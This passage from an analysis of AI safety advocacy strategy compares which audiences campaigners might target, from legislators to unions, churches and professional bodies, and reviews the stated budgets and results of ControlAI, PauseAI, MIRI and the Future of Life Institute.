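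This doesn't prove that meetings are the better use of effort, because emails take the group very little work once it has the supporters. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been the most sympathetic. A signature is also much easier to get than a vote. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer reported four experiments in two American state legislatures in which meetings with lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators. A group could therefore have a 50% success rate for signatures and a very low success rate for votes.

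Supporters spread thinly across a country also have little influence on any one politician. ControlAI has about 200,000 email subscribers, about three quarters of them American, and around 2% act when it asks them to. If the Americans were spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, each representative would get about seven messages. With a much larger budget, the group hopes to reach two million supporters in a year. Even if they all lived in the United States, each representative would get only about 90 messages at the same response rate. A hundred subscribers in a committee chair's district may have more influence than several thousand elsewhere.

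### Audiences between everyone and the experts

A group can address many audiences smaller than the public and larger than a committee of experts, such as the constituents of important legislators. Alex Amadori of ControlAI says the organization is setting up volunteer groups around the United States to meet their own members of Congress. These volunteers combine the two methods in the worked example, since they can brief a representative and also vote against her.

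Issue publics already care about one part of AI, so activists don't need to persuade them that AI matters. Parents who worry about chatbots might support a law requiring safety tests if it covered the apps their children use. But they may stop campaigning once companies set an age limit. A group that works with them should choose a request that serves both its purposes and theirs, rather than hope they will gradually adopt its other concerns.

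Unions can bring members, money and bargaining power. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract restricting how studios could use AI, without waiting for a legislature. Unions can also reach people cheaply. If a union's president asked 50,000 members to contact a legislator and 2% did, that would produce 1,000 messages, five times as many as the hypothetical advertising campaign. Members would probably also trust their president more than an advertisement from an unfamiliar group. In return, a union will expect the campaign to deal with jobs.

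Churches have members in nearly every district and in both parties, which is useful to activists who want to avoid polarization. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, to AI and human dignity. The Future of Life Institute recruited religious leaders for its statement against unsafe superintelligence. But a congregation can agree that AI should respect human dignity without supporting a pause.

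Professional bodies can help people judge technical claims they cannot assess themselves. In the 1980s, doctors campaigning against nuclear weapons explained what a bomb would do to a city's hospitals. They had no special knowledge of missiles, but people trusted them about burns and radiation. Engineers could similarly explain safety testing, and actuaries could explain small chances of enormous losses. PauseAI's German branch organized a statement calling for red lines on AI, which 152 professors signed. Professional associations often take months to agree on a position, so a group that wants their support before a vote should approach them the year before.

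Journalists and online creators reach large audiences without much work from an activist group. ControlAI credits its outreach with 22 media publications and 14 collaborations with creators, some of them paid. But a group can't control what a journalist emphasizes, as Just Stop Oil found.

### What advocacy groups do now

The main groups have chosen different audiences, and their resources are very unequal. The figures come from the organizations themselves and cover different periods.

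| Group | Main audience | Resources | Activity or claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Legislators and their constituents | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025 | 125 British lawmakers signed its statement by May 2026 |
| PauseAI | Volunteers and the public | Less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | About 200 people a month applying to volunteer by mid-2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The public, policymakers and other communicators | About $7.1 million spent in 2025 | Supporting other people who raise the alarm |
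| Future of Life Institute | Voters and politicians | "Multimillion dollar" campaign | Campaign for federal and state AI rules, launched in February 2026 |

ControlAI publishes the most detailed results. Its British staff began by writing to lawmakers they had no connections to. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) lists more than 110 supporters by January 2026, two debates in the House of Lords and over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. Fortune (2026) confirmed in July 2026 that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign. ControlAI says its only employee in Canada briefed 34 lawmakers in one month, and parliamentary committees there have held hearings on superintelligence.

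The Torchbearer assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with three people briefing lawmakers. Zero Hour, a small climate group, gained about 45, and a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union gained 87. The assessment acknowledged a conflict of interest because the assessors had ties to ControlAI. It noted that the campaigns asked for different things, and that those that changed the law or the constitution also had broad public support.

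The clearest example is the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and 412 members signed a motion supporting the law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. But British politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, so ControlAI had more persuading to do.

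ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, but the statement that British lawmakers signed asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. A lawmaker can support such regulation and still oppose a ban. In March 2026, 11 members of Parliament sponsored an amendment that would let a minister shut down AI systems in an emergency. The amendment is more specific than the statement but still far from a ban. Most of the members ControlAI reaches have no government post. Between late 2024 and late 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one.

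Miotti and colleagues estimate that a budget of $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving a ban, and $500 million a year about 30%. They would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and spend around $16 million on advertising. The first 10 percentage points would cost about $5 million a year each and the next 20 about $22.5 million each, so returns diminish quickly. The authors were asking for donations when they made these estimates, and they admit that the probabilities are mostly gut feeling.

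A commenter on ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that the plan treats politics as correcting mistakes, when it is often a conflict of interests. Miotti and colleagues reply in effect that nobody gains from extinction, so informing people should be enough. This argument works for someone who accepts that a ban would prevent extinction. But an investor who thinks the risk is tiny stands to lose a lot from a ban, and a president may fear that China would break one. More briefings won't necessarily remove either obstacle.

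PauseAI concentrates on recruiting and training volunteers. It wants about $1 million a year to grow and says it could survive on $300,000. Joseph Miller estimates that its British branch costs around £100,000 a year. PauseAI UK considers the February 2026 march in London a successful coalition effort because PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers of people. PauseAI also does some work directly with politicians, and its German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament.

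The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has far more money. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. It missed its $6 million fundraising target, but *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) describes later gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material and to help other people use what it already had. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work. Those measurements could improve some of the most uncertain numbers in the worked example.

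### What AI safety leaders would fund

The CeSIA post claims that further effort would do more good in advocacy than in research. It cites an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and its author would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. The author, who runs an organization that does this kind of advocacy, tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

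The post also relies on a survey of attendees at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders working on AI safety and other existential risks. The organizers asked which of 14 fields most needed significantly more resources, and each person could choose up to three. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (which targets companies), and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical research on AI safety, which ranked tenth.

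The survey supports putting more money into advocacy, but it doesn't settle whether advocates should address voters or officials. Only 59 attendees let the organizers publish their answers. Critics objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared views and had circulated persuasive memos beforehand. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Respondents were also slightly against giving more resources to work on the risk of AI itself taking over, which is the CeSIA post's main concern. They were more supportive of work to prevent people from using AI to seize power.

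Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI say one honest conversation is often enough to win someone over, but the post says officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. Both could be right, since a politician risks much more by fighting for a bill than by signing a statement. The post counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three who push for safety even when it hurts them politically. Once a group has collected many signatures, it may therefore achieve more by returning to the people who signed than by finding new ones.

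### When low understanding should change the plan

Public ignorance about AI matters least when a request is simple and already popular. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory AI safety standards to a deregulatory approach. A group asking for such standards, or for an off switch, doesn't need to teach people how companies train a model. Its time would be better spent finding supporters in the districts of undecided legislators and asking them to call.

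If the request is complex, such as a treaty that depends on how inspectors would check data centers, the group should spend more time on officials, and on the engineers, journalists and professional bodies that could warn voters about a bad clause. Voters still need to know what the treaty is meant to achieve, or they may accept a weak substitute.

Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI argue that vague worry about AI produces half-measures, so campaigners should talk only about extinction. This argument has some merit for a ban, because governments would have to give up economic and military advantages and would face constant pressure to make exceptions. It is much weaker for incident reporting, which people can support for many reasons.

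Understanding matters most when a policy needs support for years. A pause would give companies time to advertise against it, and people who had agreed to it after one frightening message might change their minds. Before it starts lobbying, a group could test whether support is likely to last. It could ask a few thousand people whether they support its proposal, show half of them the best counterarguments, and ask everyone again a month later. Suppose support for an off switch fell from 86% to 80%, but support for a pause fell from 60% to 35%. The group could start organizing calls about the off switch at once. For the pause, it would first need to do slower work, such as holding repeated conversations, building local groups, and training union and church leaders to answer the counterarguments when the advertising began.
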